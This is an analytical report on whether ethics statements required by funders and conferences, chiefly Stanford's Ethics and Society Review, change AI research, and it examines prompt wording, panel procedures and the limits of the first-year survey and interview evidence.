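# Requiring ethics statements from researchers: what they are asked to write, and whether it changes their research

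## Why researchers are asked to write ethics statements

In an ethics statement, researchers name possible harms of their work and say what they will do about them. Many conferences call it an impact statement. Research funders, academic conferences and some companies ask for one. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) makes it a condition of certain grants, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required one in every paper in 2020.

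Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, give the example of a team building an AI system to help keep students enrolled. Cut down to two sentences, the team's statement might run:

> The system may learn to concentrate on students who are easy to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out. We have therefore added a collaborator who studies inclusive education, and we will test whether the system works for different groups of students.

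The first sentence names a societal risk, a possible harm to people outside the study, usually after the research is finished and in use. The second offers two mitigations, steps meant to make that harm less likely or less severe. Both are also design changes, because they alter the research itself, in this case its team and its evaluation. If the researchers had named the same risk but only urged schools to use the system carefully, the research would have stayed the same.

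### What US ethics boards leave out

US universities already have ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), to protect the people who take part in research. The system grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. IRBs work under the Common Rule, a regulation that federal agencies adopted in 1991 for the research they support. Much computing research gets no review of its effects on society under this system, for two reasons.

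The Common Rule, the US federal policy on protecting research subjects, applies only to studies with human subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that these are people with whom the researcher interacts, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. AI researchers often work with data without identifiers, which the rule doesn't cover, or with public posts, which are largely exempt. SACHRP, the advisory committee on research protections at the US health department (HHS), concluded in recommendations that HHS published in July 2022 that only a subset of AI studies would need review under the rule.

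The other reason applies even to studies that reach a board. Under §46.111 of the rule, a board weighing risks should leave out the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. The Justice Department's copy of the rule still included this sentence in July 2026 (eCFR, *Criteria for IRB approval of research*). The same paragraph lets a board count the importance of the expected knowledge as a benefit. SACHRP objected that AI research may bring both gains and harms to everyone, but boards can count only the gains.

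According to SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the exclusion covers only harms that follow indirectly from a study. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with a criminal record. An IRB may consider that the results could stigmatise those families, but not that they might lead a government to put such families under surveillance, because that harm depends on a chain of later decisions. Harms from AI research also tend to depend on many later decisions. The committee expected most IRBs to conclude that the exclusion bars them from considering harm to groups from profiling or reinforced bias.

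AI research can harm people beyond those whose data it uses. PRIM&R's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, a 2022 post by Elisa Hurley, the research-ethics organisation's executive director, describes a well-known case in which hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to pick out patients who needed more intensive care. Its designers had used past health spending as a measure of medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, they had spent less, and the algorithm rated their needs too low. A board that looked only at the people in the training data would have found little to worry about, since their main risk was being re-identified, while the harm fell on patients assessed with the finished algorithm.

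Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, note that only the United States forbids its research ethics committees to consider downstream consequences, but they argue against lifting the ban as the main remedy. They write that IRBs are overloaded and that members often lack training even in the rules they already apply. Informed consent, the IRB's central tool, also cannot do much about harm to groups. If enough members of a group agree to take part in a study, others can use its findings in ways that affect the members who refused. Levi and a co-author, David Magnus, helped to design the ESR, so they have a stake in the alternative, but this does not weaken the point about consent.

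Federal reform seems unlikely to close the gap soon. HHS says in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it is considering revising the Common Rule, but its examples include wider exemptions for some low-risk research and nothing about long-range effects.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using peer review to make researchers address the harms of their work entered computing in March 2018. Members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, posted a proposal that Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues reissued in 2021 as *It's Time to Do Something*. They complained that computing papers and grant applications describe benefits and leave out harms, as if medical researchers reported what a treatment cures but not its side effects. Reviewers already help decide what is published and funded, so the proposal needed no new committee.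 Reviewers would require every paper and grant proposal to discuss its reasonably likely effects, good and bad, and to support the claims with references. As a first test of what is reasonable, the members suggested that researchers should address any relevant harm the media had reported widely.

They thought reviewers should be very critical of a grant proposal that looks harmful on balance, because taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them. They still wanted a paper that looks harmful on balance to be published, but they thought researchers who keep choosing antisocial projects should find it harder to get a job or tenure.

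Hecht and colleagues expected researchers to object that nobody can foresee how others will use a technology. They replied that researchers already predict uses whenever they claim benefits, and that some harms are obvious early on. Their example was self-driving vehicles, whose potential to disrupt the job market was obvious many years ago. Their reply seems right for any paper that opens with its promised benefits, but it is weaker for theoretical work that makes no claims about use.

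Hecht and colleagues also foresaw that some researchers would paste in stock paragraphs, and thought even those were better than silence. They may be better for disclosure, but they are unlikely to improve the design of research, because a paragraph copied from another paper cannot reflect a choice about this one. Another example concerns crowdwork, in which people do small paid tasks online. The inventor of a new crowdwork system should ideally design it so that it does not encourage very low pay. "Alternatively or additionally", she should say what policies the system needs, such as minimum-wage laws adapted to this kind of work. An inventor who only recommended policies would satisfy the reviewer without changing the system. Hecht and colleagues hypothesised that the requirement would make researchers think harder about harm, and expected better technology to follow, but they did not test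 either idea.

### Three ways a statement might change research

Researchers who have to fill a page with possible harms must spend some time imagining them, and may notice one that is easy to avoid. Waeiss and colleagues place much of their hope in this effect, because researchers are the only people present at every stage of a project. In principle, it can work even if nobody else reads the page. But researchers have to write the statement while they can still change the project, and they have to know enough about life outside their field to imagine the harms.

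A written promise may also bind the researchers who make it. Waeiss and colleagues report that at the European Research Council, the mitigations researchers commit to become part of the grant contract when a project raises complex ethical issues. This only works if someone checks and the promise is specific enough to break, unlike "We will keep fairness in mind." However, researchers who expect to be held to their promises have a reason to promise less.

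An ethics statement also lets readers object. A panel member or peer reviewer may spot a harm that the authors missed, or find their mitigation inadequate. This is the only one of the three that brings in knowledge the authors lack. Such review needs readers with time, expertise and some power over funding or publication, and Waeiss and colleagues doubt that it can easily be extended to thousands of proposals. Authors can also learn to write what satisfies reviewers. Bernstein and colleagues cite research on corporations which found that internal compliance structures do not necessarily make behaviour more ethical and can end up being just for show.

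### The problem of timing

A funder asks for the statement before the work begins, when the student-retention team can still choose its data, its partners and its measure of success. But the team can't yet observe how the system behaves, because it hasn't been built, and the project may change completely within a year. A conference asks when the paper is finished. By then the team can measure which students the system neglects, and it knows roughly who might want to use it. But it has also spent the money and trained the model. It can still hold back the code, restrict access or add a warning, but bringing in a new collaborator or using a different dataset would mean starting again. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma: by the time a technology's effects are clear, the technology is much harder to change.

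Bernstein and colleagues favor asking for ethics statements early, before researchers settle decisions about stakeholders, data, models and evaluation. This makes sense if the aim is to change the design and the important harms are the kind that Hecht and colleagues thought predictable, but it makes less sense for harms that appear only in the results. For example, a model may unexpectedly reveal something private about the people it classifies, and a statement written at the grant stage will then describe the wrong risk. Asking twice would cover both cases but would mean more work for authors and reviewers.

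### Levels of evidence

People who say that ethics statements "work" can mean very different things. Five levels of evidence keep the meanings apart.

| Level | What counts as evidence | In the student-retention project |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers name a risk | The statement describes a societal risk | The system may neglect students likely to drop out |
| Researchers promise a mitigation | The statement commits them to a step | They will test the system on different groups |
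| Researchers report a change | They say in a survey or interview that they altered the design (a self-reported change) | They tell an interviewer that they added the test |
| An outsider observes a change | Documents from before and after differ (an observed change) | The first proposal has no such test and the final paper has one |
| Harm in the world falls | People outside the study fare better than they otherwise would have | Fewer of those students drop out than under the original design |

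Researchers can stop at any of these levels. Someone may name a risk, such as job losses, without knowing what a single project could do about it. A team may promise a test in good faith and drop it when the money runs short. Researchers who tell a funder's interviewer that the review changed their design may remember more change than there was, or may have wanted to please the interviewer. By "changed" they may mean that they added one sentence to a data plan. Conversely, a team may have made a real change that no outsider can confirm, because universities and funders rarely publish the proposals they receive.

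Even an observed change may not benefit anyone. Bernstein and colleagues note that an authoritarian state could still use unbiased face recognition to track down dissidents. Researchers who removed the bias would have made a real, verifiable design change, but the dissidents would be no safer. A company may also ignore the improved system and build the cheaper one. Measuring the last level means following a technology for years and estimating what would have happened without the change, which is a lot to ask of a study of a grant programme or a conference.

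A researcher who starts writing an ethics statement, dislikes what they have written and abandons the project has made the biggest possible change to it. They will probably never submit the statement, so counts of statements and surveys of grant holders won't include them.

A change that follows an ethics statement may also have another cause. Projects shift between proposal and publication for many reasons, such as an unusable dataset, a new colleague, a technical reviewer's request for another experiment, or testing across groups becoming normal in the field. In the student-retention example, the team had already brought in its collaborator when it wrote the statement. The statement doesn't show whether its instructions led the team to look for a collaborator, or whether the collaborator had been on the project from the start and the team merely made use of the fact. Telling these apart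 would require similar projects that faced no requirement, or at least dated drafts in which a particular objection comes first and the matching change follows.

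## The Stanford prompt: risks, principles and design choices

Since 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence has released grant money only after researchers complete the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Their ethics statement must describe design decisions, so an outsider with a copy could later check whether the team carried them out. This would be easier or harder depending on how the prompt is worded.

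### The 2020 prompt

Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020* contains an early version of the prompt, from when the ESR was still called the Ethics Review Board. It tells applicants to detail the "ethical challenges and possible negative societal impacts" of their proposal and asks, "How will you mitigate them?" It suggests writing about a page, in two parts.

In the part on risks, applicants consider harm at three levels. The first is "the society targeted by the research, considered as a whole", such as American society. The second is subgroups within that society, such as LGBTQ+ people, because "marginalized subgroups may be especially vulnerable". The third is the wider world, including societies that the research does not target but may affect, for instance through abuse in developing regions.

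Considering each level can reveal something that the others miss. In the student-retention project, a team that thinks only about society as a whole may see only a gain, because more students would finish their courses. It has to look at subgroups to notice that the gain might come entirely from students who were easy to retain. If it considers the wider world, it might ask what happens when schools abroad adopt a model trained on American students.

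The other part of the prompt tells applicants to "articulate general principles that researchers in your field should use" and then to "translate those principles into specific design decisions you are making". Teams must also say how they will obtain any expertise or perspective they lack.

Researchers write the principle for other people, who will never deal with the panel. The prompt tells them to "think of what happens when someone else builds on your work", and a version that Bernstein and colleagues quote adds the case of a company that copies the work outside the researchers' control. The researchers then describe a design decision that applies the principle to their own project. In the prompt's example, a team fears that a new healthcare algorithm will be biased against Black people. The team's principle is that researchers should audit all such algorithms for risks to under-represented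 groups. For its design decision, the team describes how it will collect the data to audit its own algorithm.

Bernstein and colleagues particularly emphasized principles and design because researchers in early rounds named possible harms and then argued that these were unlikely. That argument may sometimes be correct, but it doesn't change the project. Panel members can judge whether a design decision addresses a risk, but they can hardly check a forecast of how strangers will use a technology in ten years. The drawback is that a team whose risk really is remote must still offer some mitigation, and it will probably choose one that takes little effort.

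### One entry for each risk

A later one-page template, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, strongly suggests a separate three-part entry for each risk:

- **Description:** "what is the risk?" Applicants should imagine that the research has left the lab and that a company is selling it, or that officials have turned it into policy.
- **Mitigation principle:** what rule should researchers in the field follow to reduce this risk?
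- **Research design:** how does the proposed project put the rule into practice? "What commitments are you making?"

The template makes gaps easier to see, because a risk without a commitment leaves a blank. Under the 2020 prompt, a team could describe four risks in one half of the page and address only the two easy ones in the other. The template no longer has applicants consider society, subgroups and the wider world in turn, although the ESR's public page, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, still describes statements as covering all three.

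The template's own illustrations do not quite hang together. Its sample risk is discrimination against low-income students and its sample principle is an audit before publication, but its sample commitment is to run a sensing algorithm on the user's own device. That protects privacy and does nothing for the students. Applicants who want to see a single risk carried all the way through have to turn to the template's table of common risks, which the ESR team drew from earlier proposals and panel responses. In shortened form:

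| Common risk | Example | Principle | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Data for a wellbeing-sensing algorithm include too few low-income people | Training data and evaluation should include communities the algorithm is likely to affect | Recruit low-income people for both |
| Diverse design and deployment | A school-choice algorithm ignores groups that earlier systems disadvantaged | Designers should consult the people affected | Add a lead researcher with relevant expertise; involve these groups in discussions or design |
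| Dual use | Governments or employers use sensing technology for surveillance | The people being sensed should have control | Keep all data on the user's device; argue for this approach in papers and talks |
| Harms to subgroups | Better education algorithms cost teachers their jobs | Tools should amplify teachers' abilities, not replace them | Require teacher input and oversight |

Most of these commitments are design changes, but a team could argue for privacy in papers and talks without changing its research. An outsider could easily check that commitment by reading the papers.

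### Which sentence can an outsider check?

Written out as an ethics statement, the wellbeing-sensing example might read:

> Our data collection is likely to undersample low-income people, so the algorithm may serve them badly. Such algorithms should be trained and evaluated with the communities they are likely to affect. We will recruit low-income participants, include their data in training, and listen to their views during evaluation.

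The sentence about undersampling is a forecast, and the sentence about algorithms of this kind is a rule for a whole field. Only the last sentence commits the team to anything, and readers could later check that commitment by looking in the published paper to see who took part.

A team could keep even that promise by recruiting a single low-income participant, and nobody can tell from a paper whether the researchers really listened. A stricter team might promise that at least a quarter of its participants will have household incomes below a stated figure, and that it will report the algorithm's error rate for them separately. A reader could check this in a few minutes by comparing the statement with the paper. The separate error rate matters because recruiting people does not guarantee that the algorithm works for them. Neither version of the prompt calls for a number, a deadline or the name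 of the person responsible.

Panellists ask for more detail when a team states only a principle. Stanford HAI (2024), a submission by the ESR's leaders to the US National Science Foundation, gives the example of a tool that helps doctors make decisions. The researchers worry that doctors will rely on it too much, so they adopt the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" the doctor's judgement. A panellist might reply that the principle is not enough on its own and ask how the researchers will apply it in the tool's design and use.

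### From merit review to money

HAI first reviews every proposal for scientific merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. This saves the panel a lot of reading, but researchers whom HAI turns down have to write a statement and get no ethics feedback from the panel. In Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for projects of up to $75,000, the statement fills one of the proposal's three pages.

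Bernstein and colleagues report that in the first year, at least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal with its statement, one from the proposal's broad field and one with a complementary perspective. Each wrote comments on what the harms were, whether the researchers had found ways to mitigate them, and whether they had built those mitigations into the research. Each also scored their concern from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned"). The chairs used the scores, which the researchers never saw, to choose which projects the panel should discuss together and to help decide which teams would have to reply.

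Every team received the panellists' comments anonymously. The panel cleared most of the smaller grants at this point. The other teams went through iteration, a further round in which researchers must answer the panel before HAI releases the money. A chair handled the correspondence, partly to prevent conflict between panellists and their colleagues. The chair passed each reply to the panellists and wrote back with their views, or arranged a meeting if emails didn't resolve the issues. According to the ESR's public page, the panel's feedback takes one to two weeks, and researchers attach their written replies, including any new commitments, to the original statement. These replies are probably the best record of what a team promised after the panel pressed it.

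At the end, the panel recommends the project to HAI or, as a last resort, recommends against it. HAI makes the final decision, and under the 2020 instructions its executive leadership settles any case where the panel and researchers cannot agree. Margaret Levi, a political scientist and one of the ESR's founders, describes researchers as having more freedom than this. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), she says that the ESR raises questions and that decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher. It is true that nobody can force a team to redesign its study, but the team's grant is on hold while it decides. In the first year, the panel asked 16 of 41 teams to reply and eventually supported all 41 projects.

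The procedure is weaker after a project is funded. Bernstein and colleagues planned to review each project annually through its grant report, and were arranging for HAI to request a short update on the statement. The final report requested in the 2026 call covers findings, impact, future plans, and publications and other outputs, but not whether the team kept its ESR commitments.

### Participants or society?

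Bernstein and colleagues and the later template both set the ESR beside the IRB, because many applicants mixed them up.

| | IRB | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Who might suffer harm | People who take part in the study | Society, groups within it and the wider world |
| When | During the research | After the research, for example in commercial use or public policy |
| What researchers submit | Procedures and materials for participants | Goals, people affected, principles and the design choices that follow |
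| What has to wait | Collecting data and paying participants | Release of the grant |
| If the project changes | Researchers must amend their protocol | The founders planned a yearly check |

In the first year, 14 of the 35 statements for smaller grants raised issues that were the IRB's responsibility. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, a bioethicist and another founder, recalls that one of these teams, which was developing wearable robots, had covered the risks to its participants very well but had not considered the privacy problems that could arise when people wore the robots outside the lab.

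The wording of the 2020 prompt may have contributed to this mistake. The issues it listed for applicants to consider included "autonomy and consent from those you are getting data from", which is usually an IRB question. The later template omits that phrase and includes an instruction to leave participants' privacy, safety and pay to the IRB. Applicants can still discuss these topics in an ESR statement, but only for people whom the technology affects later. For example, they would write about the wages of workers whom an AI system might replace, not payments to study volunteers.

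Some panellists also blurred the line between the ESR and the IRB by asking for more about consent or data protection, even when the statement had rightly left these out. One engineer who went through several rounds could not see how the two reviews differed and came to regard the last reply as busywork. Applicants who think the reviews duplicate each other are unlikely to redesign their research much.

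### Coaches who act like reviewers

The 2020 instructions say that the panel is not there "to act as a filter", and the later template calls it "a coach, not a reviewer". Bernstein and colleagues admit that panellists tended to behave as reviewers anyway, a role academics are used to. Panellists disagreed about how aggressively to raise problems, and at least one wanted to veto several projects. They also debated when a flaw in method becomes an ethical issue. Sociologists may treat such a flaw as ethical because a wrong result can mislead policy.

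In their comments on the 35 smaller grants, panellists raised new risks for 26 projects but offered specific mitigation strategies for only 6, and suggested a possible collaborator for 2. Finding a gap the team missed is useful and takes knowledge the team may not have, but a coach would presumably spend more time on how to fix it. One engineer said the team had hoped for a new perspective on the project, but the comments read like a paper review and picked up details missing from the statement.

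Researchers also complained that they could not tell how serious the panel thought a problem was. The panel had already scored its concern about each proposal but kept the score private. Sharing it would have helped a little, although researchers cannot tell from a single score for a whole proposal which risk matters most. Bernstein and colleagues suggest replacing some written replies with a short conversation. That might make the exchange friendlier, but the people giving advice could still hold up the grant, so researchers would have a reason not to volunteer their worst worries.

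### How much should a prompt explain?

The researchers most consistently asked for more guidance. A constraint from the funding programme kept the prompt short, and several interviewees found it vague. One engineer said it was very hard to find flaws in one's own account and wanted specific questions, such as whether a system discriminates on a protected characteristic. A medical researcher wanted help deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. Neither version of the prompt asks researchers to weigh benefits against harms or to describe the risk that remains after mitigation.

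Similar complaints come up outside Stanford. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), a paper on dialogue between disciplines in AI ethics, lists a lack of guidance and best practices among the problems with impact statements. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) recommends that conferences show authors excellent past statements, and that authors who don't know where to start look at the harms others in their field have named. But it warns that checklists lead researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy.

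A social scientist in the Stanford interviews thought writing the extra page was worth the burden because it forces people to think. Some help would be better than starting from a blank page, the social scientist said, but might make the statement "template-y". Fixed questions can also be wrong for a particular project. The panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The team answered that living near an ice sheet does not mean that a community's sea level changes more, and the panel accepted this. The researcher was relieved not to have to invent an answer for a form.

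Bernstein and colleagues noticed that many of the people who wanted more material had not spent time on what they already had. This is a good reason to put help in the prompt itself, as the later template does with its table. There is some evidence that examples help. Stanford HAI's 2024 submission describes a team that planned an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. Using the examples in the prompt, the researchers realised that others could use the tool to develop toxic chemicals. Their first idea for mitigation was weaker, and the panel asked for more.

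So examples of risks may be safer to give researchers than examples of commitments. A team still has to work out what "dual use" would mean for its own project, but it can copy a promise to recruit low-income participants almost word for word. Questions are safer still, because a team has to write its own answers. By 2024 the template included several, such as whose interests a project excludes and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions. A panel reading a few dozen statements will probably notice copied promises, but a panel reading thousands might not. Waeiss and colleagues fear that such reviews could become a perfunctory "ethics checklist" as they grow.

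It is hard to tell from the ESR's own figures whether its guidance has made answers more alike. In the 2024 submission, the most common risks were bias (80% of HAI projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%), all close to categories in the template's table. The table may list the risks these projects really pose, or applicants and panellists may find those risks because they were prompted to look for them. Comparing statements from before and after the change would help, but only people with Stanford accounts can read the later template's sample statements, because the researchers who wrote them did not want them made public. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), by contrast, publishes its *Ethics statement examples* on the open web.

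## What changed in the Stanford projects

The main evidence on whether the ESR changes research is still Bernstein and colleagues' 2021 evaluation of its first year. Of that year's 41 proposals, 6 were for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel sent all 6 large projects into iteration but only 10 of the seed projects, 3 of them more than once. It eventually supported every project because it thought each team had an adequate plan for dealing with the risks, not because it thought the projects were free of risk.

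The funding decisions are therefore weak evidence of whether the process made a difference. The panel would have supported all 41 projects whether it had persuaded every team to improve its project or approved them all without scrutiny. Bernstein and colleagues looked for evidence of changes in a survey, interviews, and the text of the statements and the panel's comments.

### The survey

They sent the survey to the lead researchers of the 35 seed grants and heard back from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58% agreed that the ESR had influenced the design of their project. Among those who had gone through iteration, the figure was 67%. These percentages stand for very few people, as the counts behind the paper's chart make clear:

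| "Influenced the design of the research project" | Had to iterate | Did not have to iterate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0 | 3 |
| Agree | 4 | 3 |
| Somewhat agree | 0 | 5 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 1 | 4 |
| Disagree | 0 | 4 |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 20 |

The 58% is 15 of 26 people, and the 67% is 4 of 6. Five of the 15 agreed only "somewhat", and without them the share falls to 10 of 26, or 38%. There were more answers than projects, presumably because some projects sent more than one.

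The survey included too few people who iterated to show that a tougher review changes more designs. Four of the six (67%) reported an influence, compared with 55% of the other respondents, but if one of the four had answered differently, the first figure would have been 50%. The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, made the result look stronger than it is by reporting it as 67% of the 16 grants that had to iterate. Six of those 16 were large grants, whose researchers Bernstein and colleagues didn't survey. The panel pressed all six of those teams for a reply, so the survey leaves out many of the projects in which the ESR intervened most.

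The version of *Ethics and society review* published in the journal PNAS gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%. This range allows for chance in a small sample but not for the 12 projects that never replied. If each of them had sent one answer, the share could have been anywhere from 39% (15 of 38), if none reported any influence, to 71%, if all did.

Everyone who answered was willing to go through the ESR again, roughly 18 of them voluntarily and 8 only if they had to. 73% thought it had made public criticism of their project less likely, including everyone who had iterated. These answers are encouraging for a university that wants to keep the process running, but they aren't evidence of design changes. Researchers may welcome a review because it protects their reputation, even if they go on to do the study they had planned.

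### What the interviewees could name

Between December 2020 and February 2021, interviewers spoke to 16 researchers from 15 of the seed projects, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Five of the projects had gone through iteration. One scripted question was "Did it lead to concrete changes in your project design?" The answers were more modest than the survey suggests:

- Four researchers could name a concrete change.
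- Six said it was too early to name one, but expected the ESR to shape the project.
- Five did not think it had changed their design.
- One thought it could have, but the panel's comments were about data collection, which the team had already finished.

Two of the four researchers described large changes. One was an engineer whose team was working on wellbeing in buildings. After what the engineer called a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel, the team began to reconsider its main question. The new question would be how to create such a system while protecting privacy, with buildings as one application. Bernstein and colleagues count this as a changed research question, but the engineer said only that "we might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy." Bernstein and colleagues do not describe the other large change. The other two researchers described smaller changes. One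 altered how the team engaged with local experts, and the other modified the project's approach to privacy and paid attention to its possible misuse.

Four of the 16 interviewees is 25%, less than half the survey's 58%. Adding the six who expected an influence later gives 10 of 16, or 63%, close to the survey result. The comparison is rough because not everyone who answered the survey gave an interview. Still, it seems likely that many people who ticked "agree" were thinking of an intention or a new way of looking at the project, and could not have pointed to a changed plan.

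Many of the projects had barely started, so even the researchers who named a change were mostly describing plans. One project, by contrast, already had its data. Some researchers apply for money for work that is already under way, so even a statement at the grant stage can come too late.

Fourteen of the 16 researchers interviewed said that the ESR made them think more about ethical issues. Eight said that it raised issues they hadn't considered, and the other six said that it made them think further about issues they already had in mind. One psychologist hadn't been aware of some ethical implications of the project's AI work until the requirement prompted a conversation with the project's co-leader. Conversations like this may well affect later decisions, but only four researchers could say what they had changed.

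### How far to trust the self-reports

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses of their evaluation. They registered no hypotheses in advance and call all their analyses exploratory. They questioned researchers only after the review, so they don't know what the researchers thought or did before it. The evaluation also had no comparison group, so some of the changes researchers credited to the ESR might have happened without it.

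A few participants said they had applied to the programme partly because of the ESR. Such people might have designed careful projects without it, in which case the survey overstates the ESR's effect. They might also be unusually willing to take advice. Either way, the results may not apply to reluctant researchers, who are the reason for making the process compulsory.

The interviews provide a weak substitute for a baseline. Ten interviewees said they dealt with research ethics frequently or increasingly, but when asked what this involved, only three mentioned anything beyond the scope of an IRB. Questions about harm to society were probably fairly new to most of them. This makes it more believable that the ESR prompted the extra thinking, but it does little to support the claims about design.

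Another worry is that the people who built the ESR also evaluated it. As a precaution, they used interviewers from outside the faculty of the ESR and the funding programme, and one co-author, a dean who supervises some of the researchers and panellists, did not analyse the data. But following their script, the interviewers began by telling grantees that the team would report to the executive committee of HAI, which had just funded them. The interviewers promised not to use names, but a grantee who hoped to apply again still had a reason to be polite, and might have wondered whether a description of the project would identify them.

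Not all of them were polite, though. Five of 16 said nothing had changed, and the engineer who regarded the last reply as busywork said the panel's questions "weren't going to change our research design in any way." Self-reports can also include changes that don't appear in documents.

On balance, the four concrete changes deserve more weight than the 58%, because someone who describes a change has to say what it was, and others could later look for it in the published work. The true number may be higher than four, because the interviews took place so early, or lower, if some teams would have made the same changes anyway.

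### Three projects, commitment by commitment

Bernstein and colleagues also describe three projects in some detail, drawing on what the teams wrote. They do not explain how they chose these projects, so the three may not be typical.

**AI tutors.** Six academics from computer science, education and psychology won a large grant for a new generation of AI tutors, which they would test online and in schools. In their statement, they promised to design tools that "force-multiply teachers" and to offer fully autonomous teaching only where no human was available. The panel asked what specifically would make the system more useful as an aid to teachers than as a replacement for them. It also asked whether the data would come from students of diverse backgrounds, and how the team would recruit them.

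The panel's remaining question was how the team would avoid the risk in the student-retention example, where an algorithm rewarded for long-term engagement might neglect groups with high drop-out rates, often poorer students. In this case the panel, not the researchers, raised the risk. The specialist in inclusive education was a member of the research team.

The team replied that, according to research, teachers are among the people least likely to lose their jobs to AI. It also agreed to design the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room with the student. The specialist in inclusive education would lead the work on representation, and the team would test whether the system still worked with diverse groups. The researchers said that solving the reward problem was one of the project's goals, and promised to involve experts in educational equity throughout.

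Keeping a teacher in the room is the most substantial of these commitments, because it rules out some products the team could otherwise have built. An observer could easily check it in a school, but it is less clear what it means for the online trials. The answer on the reward problem is the weakest. The panel had asked how the team would keep the tutor from neglecting some students, and the team more or less answered that it would study the question. That may be fair for an open research problem, but the team didn't say what it would do if the tutor did neglect some students.

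**Remote sensing.** A team from earth science and computer science won a seed grant to work on models that interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability work. In their statement, they worried that armies and intelligence agencies in authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, and that the models might work less well in some parts of the world. They argued that the project added little to the surveillance risk because such states could already collect the data they needed. They promised to work only on sustainability and to test the models worldwide, particularly in Africa, because similar models focus on America.

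The panellists were not convinced by the team's response to the risk of surveillance. They objected that naming a malicious use would not prevent it, and that the team was assuming malicious actors would prefer other datasets. They approved of a "paired forensic model", presumably a second model for detecting misuse, and suggested gathering data on how people in each area are currently surveyed. They then let the project through without asking for a reply, so the researchers were free to ignore the objections. Bernstein and colleagues do not say how the researchers responded.

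**Stress sensing.** Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering won a seed grant to measure stress at work without invasive equipment. They saw that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use the technology to watch people, but promised only to take privacy and user agency seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. One panellist also pointed them to earlier work in which researchers had committed to telling participants their own stress levels.

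After a meeting with one of the ESR's chairs, the team wrote back about how it would protect its data. It still hadn't addressed what it could do early in the research about risks that would arise once a company sold the technology. Eventually the researchers committed to explaining in every paper from the project how their design protected privacy and why this mattered. The panel decided this was enough for the level of risk.

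Sorted by what they alter, the commitments look like this:

| Project | Commitment | What it alters | When the team made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors | Assume a teacher is in the room | Design | After the panel's questions |
| AI tutors | Have the specialist in inclusive education lead on representation | Design | After the panel's questions |
| AI tutors | Involve experts in educational equity | Design, but open-ended | After the panel's questions |
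| AI tutors | Test with diverse groups | Evaluation | After the panel's questions |
| Remote sensing | Work only on sustainability | Little, since this was already the project's purpose | In the first statement |
| Remote sensing | Build a paired forensic model | Design | Unclear |
| Remote sensing | Test worldwide, especially in Africa | Evaluation | In the first statement |
| Stress sensing | Explain the privacy protections in every paper | Only what the papers will say | After the panel's questions |

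The tutoring project is the best evidence for the panel's influence, because its researchers made specific promises after the panel raised specific objections. The remote-sensing team had already promised its worldwide tests in its first statement. The prompt may have led the team to plan those tests, or the team may have described tests it was going to run anyway.

The stress-sensing project is more worrying. The panel asked for design features, pressed the team again, and settled for a paragraph in future papers. That paragraph could still help, because the researchers must have had some privacy protections to write about, and a Stanford team that argues for them in print may influence what others in the field build. But this depends on the protections being good. The model commitments in Stanford's later template are better in this respect, because they combine such advocacy with a concrete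 design choice, keeping all data on the user's device.

All three histories end when the panel approved the project, so they record only what the researchers promised. Checking whether they kept those promises would require looking at the finished research.

### Risks the researchers had left out

The panel's comments are better evidence on a narrower question, which is how much researchers leave out when they write on their own. One of the paper's authors sorted the risks in every seed-grant statement and every panel comment into 14 themes, and a second author repeated this for a subset. They agreed almost perfectly, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.96. (Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is the maximum.)

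Panellists raised new risks in 26 seed proposals, including 8 of the 10 that had to iterate and 18 of the 25 that didn't. One panellist, by contrast, thought a statement so thorough that it could serve as a prototype for others.

Researchers wrote most often about unrepresentative data or participants, in 18 statements. Only 7 discussed harm to particular groups, the theme panellists added most often (11 cases). Perhaps people who work with data every day are quicker to notice who is missing from a dataset than to ask who the finished system would harm if it worked as intended.

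A funder that filed these statements unread would lose the benefit of review, since in about three-quarters of cases an informed colleague could add something after reading the proposal. Researchers might also write worse statements if they didn't expect anyone to read them. One engineer recalled that the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because a panel was going to look at the project and "we don't want to be embarrassed".

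The figure of 26 probably overstates how much the researchers had failed to consider, because any risk missing from their statements of about a page counted as new. One interviewee complained that the team had already thought of most of what the panel listed. In six proposals, panellists raised matters that belonged to the IRB. Half of the researchers said in interviews that the ESR had raised issues new to them, which suggests a lower figure but is still a lot for people who had just written a page on the subject.

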